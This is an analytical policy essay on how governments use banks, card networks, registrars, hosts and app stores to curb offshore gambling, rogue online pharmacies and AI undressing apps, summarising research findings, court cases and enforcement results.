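Many governments try to draw players away from illegal sites by giving them an attractive legal one, a policy called channelling. They judge its success by the licensed share:

*licensed share = licensed revenue ÷ (licensed revenue + unlicensed revenue).*

Revenue here means what players lose, which is their stakes minus their winnings. Licensed companies report theirs, but regulators have to estimate the rest.

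The foreign share of Norwegian gambling depends on which games are counted. Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) put foreign companies' Norwegian revenue at about 1.9 billion kroner in 2025, or about 13 percent of all gambling in the country. That total includes lottery tickets, which few people would go to an offshore casino to buy. The two legal companies earned 4.15 billion kroner online from games that compete with foreign ones, so the foreign share of that market was 1.9 of 6.05 billion kroner, or 31 percent.

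The regulator reached the 1.9 billion figure by combining surveys, the legal companies' own estimates and website traffic. The traffic estimate assumed that a visitor to a foreign site loses as much per visit as a visitor to Norsk Tipping. This probably makes the estimate too low, because Norsk Tipping limits losses and many foreign sites do not. But the traffic figures come from a panel of web users that may exaggerate visits, which could make the estimate too high. If foreign revenue were twice as high, the foreign share would be 48 percent.

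A year earlier, Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025) had put the foreign share of competing games at a quarter, down from a third in 2023. The regulator warned against concluding that the share had since grown again, because the new estimate used different sources. The foreign companies that once supplied revenue figures had left, so successful enforcement had made the remaining market harder to measure.

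Surveys give a more favourable picture. The share of Norway's online casino players who said they had last played on a foreign site fell from 44 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to a switch from telephone interviews to a web panel in 2023. People may also answer wrongly because they don't know a site is unlicensed, a problem the Gambling Commission's *Introduction and context* raises about Britain.

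Sweden, which licenses private companies, reported a licensed share of 84 percent for 2025, down from 86 percent two years before. The betting company ATG suggests the real figure could be as low as 73 percent, according to AlienWP's *Sweden gambling channelization rate falls to 84% in 2025, Spelinspektionen reports* (2026). Licensed companies often cite low estimates when they argue for lighter rules, but the regulator's figure could still be wrong.

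A high licensed share can also hide much of the harm, because the players a government most wants to protect may be the last to leave unlicensed sites. Of the 422 first-time calls to Norway's gambling helpline in 2025 that were mainly about online casinos, 65 percent mentioned only foreign companies. In Sweden, people who have excluded themselves from all licensed gambling are turning to unlicensed sites, which don't check the self-exclusion register.

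### Malta and Curaçao

Malta licenses companies that take bets from across Europe, often from countries where they have no local licence. Courts in Austria and Germany have ordered some of them to refund players' losses on the grounds that the bets were illegal. These are private judgments, which, unlike fines, EU countries must normally enforce for one another. In 2023 Malta passed a law requiring its courts to refuse to enforce a judgment that conflicts with the legality of a service Malta has licensed.

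EU law allows a court to refuse a judgment that clearly violates its country's public policy, but the exception is meant to be narrow. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta in 2025. In January 2026 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened players' claims by holding that the law of a player's home country generally governs a damages claim against the directors of a foreign gambling company. That case did not decide whether Malta's law is valid. A player who wins in Vienna can still pursue the company's money in any other EU country.

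In Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, four companies used to hold master licences and sell hundreds of websites the right to operate under them, so the government had little direct control over the sites. The Netherlands made reform a condition of financial help during the pandemic. Under a law in force since December 2024, a public authority licenses each gambling company directly and can revoke its licence.

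Some companies that dislike the new rules have instead obtained licences from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, a country whose ship registry is also on the Paris MoU's black list. Ships with a poor flag can be inspected when they enter a port, but online casinos face no such inspection, so only banks and other intermediaries can make a poor licence a disadvantage.

### Cryptocurrency, vouchers and India's ban

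Cryptocurrency weakens payment blocking because the player's bank no longer deals with the casino. The player buys coins from an exchange and sends them to the casino, so the bank sees only a payment to the exchange, which may be legal. Prepaid vouchers have a similar effect, since a player can buy one in a shop and enter its number on a website. Prepaid cards, which the American rule covers, are easier to control because they run on the card networks and so transmit the merchant's code.

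These methods are inconvenient for players, who have to open an account with an exchange or go to a shop, and the price of the coins may fall before they cash out. Governments can also regulate exchanges as they do banks. Australia has banned its licensed bookmakers from accepting cryptocurrency and credit cards since June 2024. The ban protects their customers from betting with borrowed money, but it lets offshore sites offer payment options that licensed bookmakers can't.

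India adopted a much broader payment ban in August 2025. Its Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act prohibits online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance, and forbids banks and payment companies from processing payments for them. Offenders face up to three years in prison. Dream11, a fantasy-sports company that sponsored the national cricket team, stopped its paid contests within days.

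Dream11 had its staff, bank accounts and customers in India, so the government could have enforced the ban against it without the help of banks. The duty on banks matters more for offshore sites, which often collect deposits through accounts rented from ordinary Indians. To a bank, such a deposit looks like a transfer between two individuals. The ban may therefore have removed the companies that were easiest to supervise and sent some of their players to offshore sites, which are the hardest to supervise.

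### When payment blocking worked

Payment blocking has worked best against companies that had other interests to protect. PartyGaming wanted to keep its stock-market listing, and Kindred wanted to keep its licences in other countries. Such companies could have gone on disguising payments, but the risk to the rest of their business was too great. The merchant code is therefore useful even though a dishonest company can evade it, because a company that uses a false code to avoid being blocked creates evidence of fraud.

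The companies that replace them usually have less to lose. In the United States, PokerStars replaced PartyGaming, and smaller sites such as Bovada later replaced PokerStars. In Norway, the best-known foreign companies have largely left, but others still earn nearly 2 billion kroner a year. Lotteritilsynet nevertheless thinks that the payment ban has "probably" done more than any other measure to move players to legal sites.

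A legal alternative seems to help. Some Norwegians told the regulator that they switched to Norsk Tipping after a refused payment or blocked site alerted them that a company was unlicensed. But the number of people who play Norsk Tipping's casino games has doubled to 400,000 in five or six years, and the regulator worries that this will create new gambling problems. Norway combined its legal casino with payment blocking, so we cannot separate the effects of the two there. Australia will provide a better test from 2027, when it will have payment blocking but still no legal online casino.

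Payment blocking would be much weaker against an AI service that is free or funded by advertising. A casino needs its players' money, but a chatbot can answer people who pay nothing, as DeepSeek's does. A government could forbid local companies to advertise on the service, which might work if the service depended on them. If investors or paying customers in other countries covered its costs, the government would have no local payment to block. But each answer uses computing power, so a provider that can earn nothing from a country has less reason to keep serving it, especially with its most expensive models.

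## Rogue online pharmacies and the companies they depend on

A rogue online pharmacy sells prescription drugs to people without a valid prescription, often from another country. Like an offshore casino, it needs to take card payments. Gambling laws put a duty on banks directly, but the pressure on rogue pharmacies' banks came mostly from card networks and brand owners. A pharmacy also relies on other companies to advertise it, keep its website running and deliver the pills, so a government could pursue several suppliers.

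### How the trade worked

Around 2010, most pharmacies that advertised through spam belonged to affiliate programs. The program designed the websites, arranged card payments and had a supplier, usually in India, mail the pills to the customer. Independent advertisers called affiliates found customers through spam email or by manipulating search results, and typically earned 30 to 40 percent of each sale. If a program closed, its affiliates could advertise for another.

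In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced one such sale. On 27 October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain that a Russian company had registered nine days earlier. The computer that translated the domain name into an address was in China, the website was on a machine in Brazil and the payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and the package arrived from Chennai in India ten days later.

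### Following spam to the bank

The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months to find out which of these suppliers mattered most. They grouped sites with similar pages and identified 45 programs, of which 30 sold medicines and the rest sold imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The 45 programs used about 69,000 domains in total.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, limiting their pharmacy orders to herbal and over-the-counter products for legal reasons. They paid with prepaid Visa cards from a company that let them see which bank received each payment. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 payments were completed. All but seven of those orders arrived.

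Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. Three of them served the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam for the goods studied. Because this figure is a share of spam, it gives too much weight to programs that sent a lot of spam but sold little. It also depends on the assumption that each program used the same banks for all its sites, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

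Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar (a company that registers domain names for customers) accounting for almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. But a seller who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar and had about 900 registrars to choose from. Web hosting cost as little as $30 a month.

A new bank was much harder to find. Few banks knowingly accepted such sellers, and opening an account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

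### What the sellers' records showed

Two rival Russian operations, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, hacked each other, and their records leaked, along with those of SpamIt, GlavMed's sister program. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses the leaked records to reconstruct $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. The researchers found all their own earlier test orders in the records, which suggests the records were not forged.

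The most detailed accounts are RX-Promotion's for March to September 2010, when it took in $7.8 million.

| Where the money went | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Affiliates' commissions | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Domains | 1.5% |
| Servers and hosting | 0.8% |
| Other costs, including staff and fines | 12.4% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

Doubling the price of payment processing would have nearly eliminated RX-Promotion's profit, while the program would have kept most of its profit if domains had doubled in price.

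Banks and payment companies also held some of the sellers' money. Customers can reverse a card payment months later, and the seller's bank is liable if the seller has vanished. Payment companies therefore commonly withheld 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for up to 180 days. On those terms, they would have held about $670,000 of RX-Promotion's money at any time, or nearly four months' profit. RX-Promotion could have lost all of it if a bank closed its accounts over a complaint.

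In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, a bank in Iceland closed the accounts that RX-Promotion used to take payments for controlled drugs such as opioids. The program could not take card payments for these drugs again until August, when its payment company found banks in Azerbaijan. RX-Promotion lost money in at least one month of that period. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment companies, but three of these handled 84 percent of the revenue.

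### What happened when brand owners complained

In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and introduced larger fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Banks needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new high-risk online merchants. In talks that involved the White House, the card networks had also agreed with brand owners on a faster way to handle complaints. A drug or software company could buy its own product from a suspicious site and report the purchase. The card network then identified the seller's bank and told it to act.

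These contracts bound banks that American law could not easily reach. A bank in Azerbaijan might break no local law by serving a pharmacy that mailed pills to Ohio, but it had agreed to Visa's rules and could be fined under them or lose its right to serve merchants. Concern for its reputation seems to have influenced at least one bank even before the new rules. In February 2011 a Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts of this kind, and its parent company announced that it had dropped a customer involved in spam.

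For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues attempted 676 purchases from 40 programs over two years and obtained data on about 170 complaints. In nearly all cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had stopped working.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
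|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints mostly drove pharmacies to another bank. Complaints seem to have put more of the software sellers out of business, although the 38 percent figure for those sellers represents only six accounts. Messages on Russian-language forums support the figures. One participant wrote in late 2011 that the sun was setting on the trade in pirated software, and a week later that all the programs had closed.

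The difference probably had more to do with how persistently companies complained than with what was being sold. One large software company had pursued every program it could find and then complained about each new account. Drug companies complained less thoroughly, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

Sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to check their orders, and others asked for a copy of a driving licence. One illegal pharmacy began to ask new customers for a prescription, apparently because so many of them were investigators. The sellers also lost real customers because of these checks. After one program demanded photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

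Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the pharmacy payments carried the correct merchant code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. McCoy and colleagues also found a software seller taking payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Many banks closed accounts used this way as soon as they learned of the deception, even if no brand owner had complained.

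Two software programs kept their banks simply by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's. Some pharmacies likewise began to offer sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, under its generic name. That might satisfy a company protecting its trademark, but it doesn't make sildenafil any safer for a heart patient who buys it without seeing a doctor.

### Google, UPS and FedEx

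American prosecutors pursued companies that carried the pharmacies' advertisements and parcels. Google had known since 2003 that it was generally illegal for Canadian pharmacies to ship prescription drugs to Americans, but it kept selling advertisements to these pharmacies and helped some of them improve their campaigns. Investigators set up fake pharmacy sites to see which advertisements Google would accept.

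In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. The sum combined Google's revenue from the pharmacies' advertisements with the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google gave up more than it had earned from the ads.

By then Google had already changed its policy. After learning of the investigation in 2009, it began requiring online pharmacies to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the state bodies that license pharmacies. The threat of prosecution therefore seems to have mattered more than the eventual payment.

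The parcel company UPS also settled. Between 2003 and 2010, some of its employees knew that internet pharmacies were shipping drugs without valid prescriptions, but the company had no procedure for closing the pharmacies' accounts. UPS forfeited $40 million it had received from such pharmacies and promised a compliance program, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *UPS Agrees To Forfeit $40 Million In Payments From Illicit Online Pharmacies* (2013).

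FedEx faced similar allegations but went to trial. It risked fines of up to $1.6 billion (AJOT, *FedEx Beats U.S. Case Over Illegal Online Drug Shipments*, 2016). Prosecutors said they had emails showing that managers knew some customers of online pharmacies had died. FedEx replied that it could not be expected to know what was in every parcel (Mukherjee, *Feds Drop Charges Claiming FedEx Knowingly Trafficked Illegal Prescription Drugs*, 2016).

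Prosecutors dropped the case in the first week of the trial, before FedEx had presented its defence. Judge Charles Breyer called the company "factually innocent". He said FedEx had repeatedly asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to name a customer that was shipping illegal drugs, so it could stop serving them. The agency was unwilling or unable to name one, according to WNYC's *Justice Department Drops Charge That FedEx Shipped For Illegal Pharmacies* (2016).

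Because UPS settled, no court tested whether its employees' general awareness was enough for a conviction. The FedEx case suggests that prosecutors need better proof of knowledge and intent. A government can create much of that proof by telling a company which customers are breaking the law. A parcel or cloud company that keeps serving a customer after such a warning can hardly claim it didn't know.

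### Registrars that refuse to act

A registrar can suspend a domain, which takes the website offline, and lock it so that the owner cannot transfer it elsewhere. NABP's *Rogue Rx Activity Report* (2022) calls domain names the illegal sellers' "most important resources". A seller who no longer accepts cards has no merchant account to lose, and although a domain costs almost nothing to replace, an established site that loses its domain also loses its search ranking and the traffic from bookmarks. Sellers reduce this loss by keeping thousands of backup domains.

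Whether a rogue pharmacy's domain is suspended depends largely on the registrar. LegitScript (2022), a company that monitors online pharmacies, complains that some registrars demand a court order before they will act. It points out that their contract with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires them to investigate reports of abuse and "respond appropriately", but this wording lets a reluctant registrar argue that suspension is inappropriate. Even so, LegitScript credits its program with helping to stop about 90,000 rogue pharmacy sites, though it does not say how many reopened under other names.

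In a 2020 pilot, the US Food and Drug Administration reported sites directly to the companies that manage domain names, and nearly 30 domains offering illegal opioids went offline, according to Senator Rubio's office. A bill Rubio reintroduced in April 2024 would have required such companies to lock a reported domain within 24 hours and suspend it within seven days, according to Congress.wiki's summary. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended.

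The bill also covered registries, which manage all the names with a given ending. An American company manages .com, so the United States could take down a .com pharmacy even if its registrar was abroad and uncooperative, but it would not have this power over names ending in .ru.

### Whether the trade shrank or moved

Spam fell to a historically low share of email around the time of the card networks' campaign, but it was rising again by June 2012, according to Krebs (2012), the journalist who gave researchers the leaked databases. Police had also shut down several large spam networks, so the payment campaign accounts for only part of the fall. A decade later, NABP still counted tens of thousands of illegal pharmacy sites and found that sellers had turned to cryptocurrency and wire transfers after losing card payments. Many customers will not pay in those ways, so each site may sell less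 than it used to.

Police figures do not show whether the illegal medicine trade is growing or shrinking. Interpol has coordinated raids on illegal medicine sellers since 2008 as Operation Pangea. In the round it announced in June 2025, authorities in 90 countries arrested 769 people, seized medicines worth $65 million and shut down about 13,000 websites, social media pages, channels and automated accounts. In 2021 they had seized $23 million worth and removed about 113,000 web links. These totals are hard to compare because the 2021 operation lasted a week, the later one lasted about six months, and the two counted different things online. Seizures also rise when customs officers search harder, whether or not the trade has grown.

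Demand for weight-loss injections has given illegal sellers a valuable new product. In 2023 researchers at the University of Pécs in Hungary ordered semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, from six websites that asked for no prescription. Three sellers sent nothing and demanded more money, supposedly for customs. The three vials that arrived were far less pure than their labels claimed and contained 29 to 39 percent more semaglutide than stated. An overdose of the drug can put someone in hospital. Six orders are too few to describe the whole market.

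Some of the supply has also moved closer to the customer. In October 2025 British officials raided a workshop in Northampton and found more than 2,000 injection pens containing tirzepatide, an approved weight-loss drug, or retatrutide, which no regulator had approved. A seller with a workshop in the customer's country does not need to get parcels through customs, and one who finds customers on social media may not need a website or a merchant account. But unlike the operators of GlavMed, such a seller is within reach of the local police.

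The trade seems to have moved to other channels more than it shrank. The older methods became less profitable, but sellers found other ways to advertise and get paid.

### Objections to enforcement by private companies

Measures against rogue pharmacies also affect lawful ones. Canadian pharmacies could not get the certification that Google required, even if they followed Canadian law. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Canadian regulators do not supervise drugs shipped to Americans, and that many of these pharmacies sell drugs from other countries. Visa also classes all online pharmacies as high-risk, whether or not they are lawful. A high-risk seller may pay 10 percent or more of its revenue to process payments, while an ordinary shop pays less than 2 percent, so a small lawful pharmacy could struggle to sell online at all.

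Private companies also have to decide who is breaking the law. A registrar that demands a court order may be protecting a criminal, but it may also not know whether a pharmacy on another continent has a valid licence. NABP criticises registrars that defend their customers' "right" to use domains as they wish, and wants the law to compel them to act. Under the 2024 bill, however, the owner of a suspended domain would have appealed to the same body that had reported it. An independent appeal would be fairer and might make registrars more willing to act quickly.

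Finally, some patients lose access to cheaper medicines. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy and colleagues found that ten Viagra tablets cost about $194 from legitimate American retailers, while RX-Promotion charged $23 for the generic equivalent and GlavMed $43, before shipping. Many buyers must have been satisfied, because repeat customers provided 27 percent of GlavMed's revenue and 38 percent of SpamIt's, though the researchers could not vouch for the drugs' quality. Sellers described the campaign against them as protectionism for Western drug companies.

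Most of these customers were not buying treatment for a serious illness. Drugs for erectile dysfunction and related products brought in at least three quarters of drug revenue at GlavMed and SpamIt, and commonly abused drugs brought in about a third at RX-Promotion. But the three programs filled roughly 190,000 orders for conditions such as infections, depression and heart disease. A bank that closes a pharmacy's account cuts off these patients along with people buying opioids.

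Lower legal prices can reduce this harm and take customers from illegal sellers. Sildenafil had been the rogue pharmacies' best-selling product, but they lost much of their price advantage on it when a generic version went on legal sale in the United States in 2017. Semaglutide is still under patent there, so illegal sellers can undercut the legal price.

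## AI undressing apps and pressure on their suppliers

An undressing app uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude image or pornographic video. One picture is enough, and customers often take it from the person's social media account. Most services give away a few images and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 each. The people shown are mostly women and girls who did not consent. Like rogue pharmacies, many of these services have hidden owners abroad and depend on ordinary companies for hosting, advertising and payment. Unlike the pharmacies, they ship nothing that customs officers or parcel companies could stop.

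Authorities can often reach the customers more easily than the operators. In 2024 a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation for making nude images of classmates. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool they had used was still online.

### What the sites buy from ordinary companies

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 undressing sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 study for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The sites' source code suggested that 62 of them used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Together, the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, according to WIRED's report on the study. Indicator estimated their revenue at about $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making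 millions*. That averages roughly $420,000 per site, though a few popular sites probably earn most of the total.

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a larger survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, covered 181 sites. Cloudflare served 104 of them, and one registrar had sold 65 of the domain names. ISD found no sign that these suppliers knew their role. There are also fewer operators than sites. When ISD scrutinized 28 of the busier sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed related because they shared an icon.

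ISD concludes that a few suppliers could disrupt much of the trade, but that operators can quickly switch suppliers. Rogue pharmacies could replace a lost domain just as easily, even though one registrar had sold many of their domains. Cloudflare is harder to replace than a domain name, but it has competitors.

Payment again looks like the harder service to replace, and operators have put a lot of effort into getting around payment restrictions. Many sites display card companies' logos, though ISD did not check whether the cards worked. On the sites it examined closely, apparent card checkouts often went through a cryptocurrency company, so a bank might never learn what the customer was buying. One site with over a million visits a month recruited people to accept customers' money through their personal payment-app accounts and pass it on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.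 Offshore gambling sites collect deposits in India in much the same way.

Some services also accept Stars, the messaging app Telegram's internal currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google can see that a customer bought Stars, but presumably only Telegram can see what the customer spends them on.

The sites recruit affiliates as the pharmacies did, and pay similar commissions. One offers up to 40 percent of revenue and claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

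### Advertisements and app stores

In June 2025 Meta sued a company in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly got around its ad checks. 404 Media had reported that one of the company's sites got about 90 percent of its traffic from Meta's platforms, so the site could have lost most of its customers without the ads.

Other operators kept advertising. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that Meta ran at least 9,156 ads for 11 undressing tools from 10 September 2025, three months after the suit. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted at least 4,431 more from 4 December. Some of these seemed to lead to scammers who took the money and delivered no nudes.

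The largest sites depend much less on advertising. ISD estimated that the ten busiest sites in its survey got 52.5 percent of their visits from people who went straight to the site and 25 percent from unpaid search results. Display advertisements brought 2.7 percent and social media 3.6 percent. Stopping the advertisements would therefore mainly hurt newer services that people don't yet know about.

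App stores responded more clearly to pressure. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) says that in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women, although both companies' rules forbade them. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that the apps had over 700 million downloads and more than $117 million in revenue. Android Authority notes that the stores keep up to 30 percent of such revenue, which would be as much as $35 million here. But some of the apps were general image editors, so these totals include many customers who never used them to undress anyone.

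Apple removed 28 of the apps after the watchdog and a television network contacted it, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). In April, a second study by Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions were still leading people to such apps. The apps in that study had 483 million downloads, according to Ticong's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (2026). In May, a coalition of 55 American groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google (EPIC, 2026).

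ISD easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. The companies had evidently been able to keep such apps out of the results all along, and they acted after months of bad publicity rather than under an order. An app that avoids the obvious words and calls itself a photo editor can still get through.

### Suits and orders against the operators

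San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Chiu relied on laws against deepfake and child pornography and on California's unfair competition law. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reported that his office did not yet know who owned many of the sites.

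By June 2025 ten sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California", according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. That wording covers both sites that closed and sites that only blocked users in California. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that internet intermediaries helped the city. MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) reports that one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such sites again. The payment equals about three months' revenue for one site at Indicator's average, so the ban probably mattered more than the money.

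Progress then slowed. In February 2026 Chiu told Mantzarlis that a total of 11 sites had closed, "at least in California" (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). The city had served papers on eight defendants. Two had settled, and the city expected default judgments against at least three for failing to respond. Collecting penalties from those three abroad would be as difficult as collecting a fine from Clearview AI. But a judgment that also forbids them to run the sites could be useful, because the city could show it to their American hosts and registrars.

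Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also fined one of the three £50,000 in November 2025 for having no age checks, and a further £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The fines did little to change the rest of the trade. On 1 April 2026, more than eight months after age checks for pornography became compulsory, ISD could reach 163 of the 181 sites it studied from Britain. Two verified that users were adults, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were, and 100 did not ask at all.

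Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got a quicker result with a British company whose services Australians visited about 100,000 times a month. Schoolchildren were among the victims. eSafety issued a formal warning in September 2025, and the company, which faced fines of up to A$49.5 million, withdrew its services from Australia by late November. Australia was a small part of its business, so leaving was probably cheaper than building safeguards or risking a fine. People in Australia could presumably still use the services through a virtual private network.

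In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind one of the best-known services to stop processing Italian users' data. The service's main domain had 1.98 million visits worldwide that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator. These global totals do not show how the order affected use in Italy, but the operator had a growing business elsewhere and little reason to fear the Garante.

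### Two sites that lost a supplier

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and the resulting loss of data made it impossible to continue. Journalists were about to name a man they had linked to running the site, so fear of exposure may also have contributed.

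MrDeepFakes was more vulnerable than an undressing app because its value lay in a large collection of videos and a community of users. An operator who loses an undressing site can put the same software on another domain within hours.

Civitai, an American site where people share AI image models, shows what a payment company can achieve against a business that wants to stay respectable. The models shared there include small add-ons that teach a model to reproduce a particular real person's face. According to ISD, researchers have found nearly 35,000 such add-ons available to the public since late 2022, most of them on sites of this kind. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because the site would not give up sexually explicit content. Within days Civitai banned models of real people, telling users that it had to do so to continue talks with other payment companies.

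The card processor had objected to explicit content in general, most of which involves no real person. Civitai kept that content, accepted cryptocurrency in the meantime, and dropped the models that were doing the most harm to others. Victims benefited even though the dispute was mainly about other content. New legislation was also coming into force, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only cause.

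Users soon copied more than 5,000 of the models to another large model-sharing platform, 404 Media reported in July 2025. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

### Laws on tools, images and suppliers

Until recently, most laws dealt with the people who shared the images and the platforms that carried them. Britain and the EU now also forbid supplying the tools used to make them.

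| Who has the duty | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the tool | Crime since 29 June 2026 | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Not covered by the federal Take It Down Act |
| Person who makes an image of an adult | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Mostly left to national criminal law | Not covered by the Act unless the person publishes the image |
| Platform that carries images | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid report | Must act on notices of illegal content | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 |
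| Companies that serve the tool's supplier | Hosts must act once they know | Large app stores and search engines must assess and reduce risks | California allows suits against those that knowingly help |

The British offence of making an image comes from an earlier statute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the 48-hour rule also covers copies of a reported image.

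Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes or supplies an undressing tool can go to prison for up to three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool is for making intimate images, so a website disclaimer is unlikely to help. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person shown. A separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images was still not in force in August 2026.

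The offence applies to British nationals and British-registered companies even when they act abroad, and to directors who consented. ISD found that one of the busiest services had companies registered in both England and Belize, and used separate companies to collect payments and provide the service. ISD thinks the English registration makes it easier to get payment processing. The operators can give up that registration to escape the new law, but they may then find it harder to take card payments.

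A host does not commit the offence if it did not know it was storing such a tool and removes it promptly on finding out. Police or campaigners can therefore put a host at legal risk by telling it what its customer does. A company that only keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery need only remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered removal. The Act creates no specific duty for payment companies.

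The EU's ban came through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. It covers systems meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies only to images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so many of the pictures in the Grok scandal, which put real women in bikinis, would fall outside it.

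The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Most undressing services are small. A site earning Indicator's average of about $420,000 a year would face a fine of at most about $30,000, less than a month's revenue. The fine seriously threatens a company like xAI or Google but hardly threatens a business that exists only to undress people. National prosecutors can still use criminal law against the people who run such a business.

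The Commission seems to have recognised that it needs the intermediaries. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act because these companies are not the apps' providers.

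American federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. This helps victims whose images are already circulating, but the company whose tool made the images can keep selling it. California passed a law in October 2025 that lets public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help undressing services operate. Because many of the suppliers are American, such a state law could reach further than a foreign ban on the tools.

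### Where the traffic went

No one has tracked a fixed set of undressing sites and all their replacement domains from before the first lawsuits to the present. The available counts use different definitions. The earliest comes from the research company Graphika.

| Count | Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors |
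| Sites that San Francisco sued | January to June 2024 | 16 | 33 million visits |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis | Six months to mid-2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator, ten of the top sites | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD, all sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors |
| ISD, ten busiest sites | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | 54 million visits |

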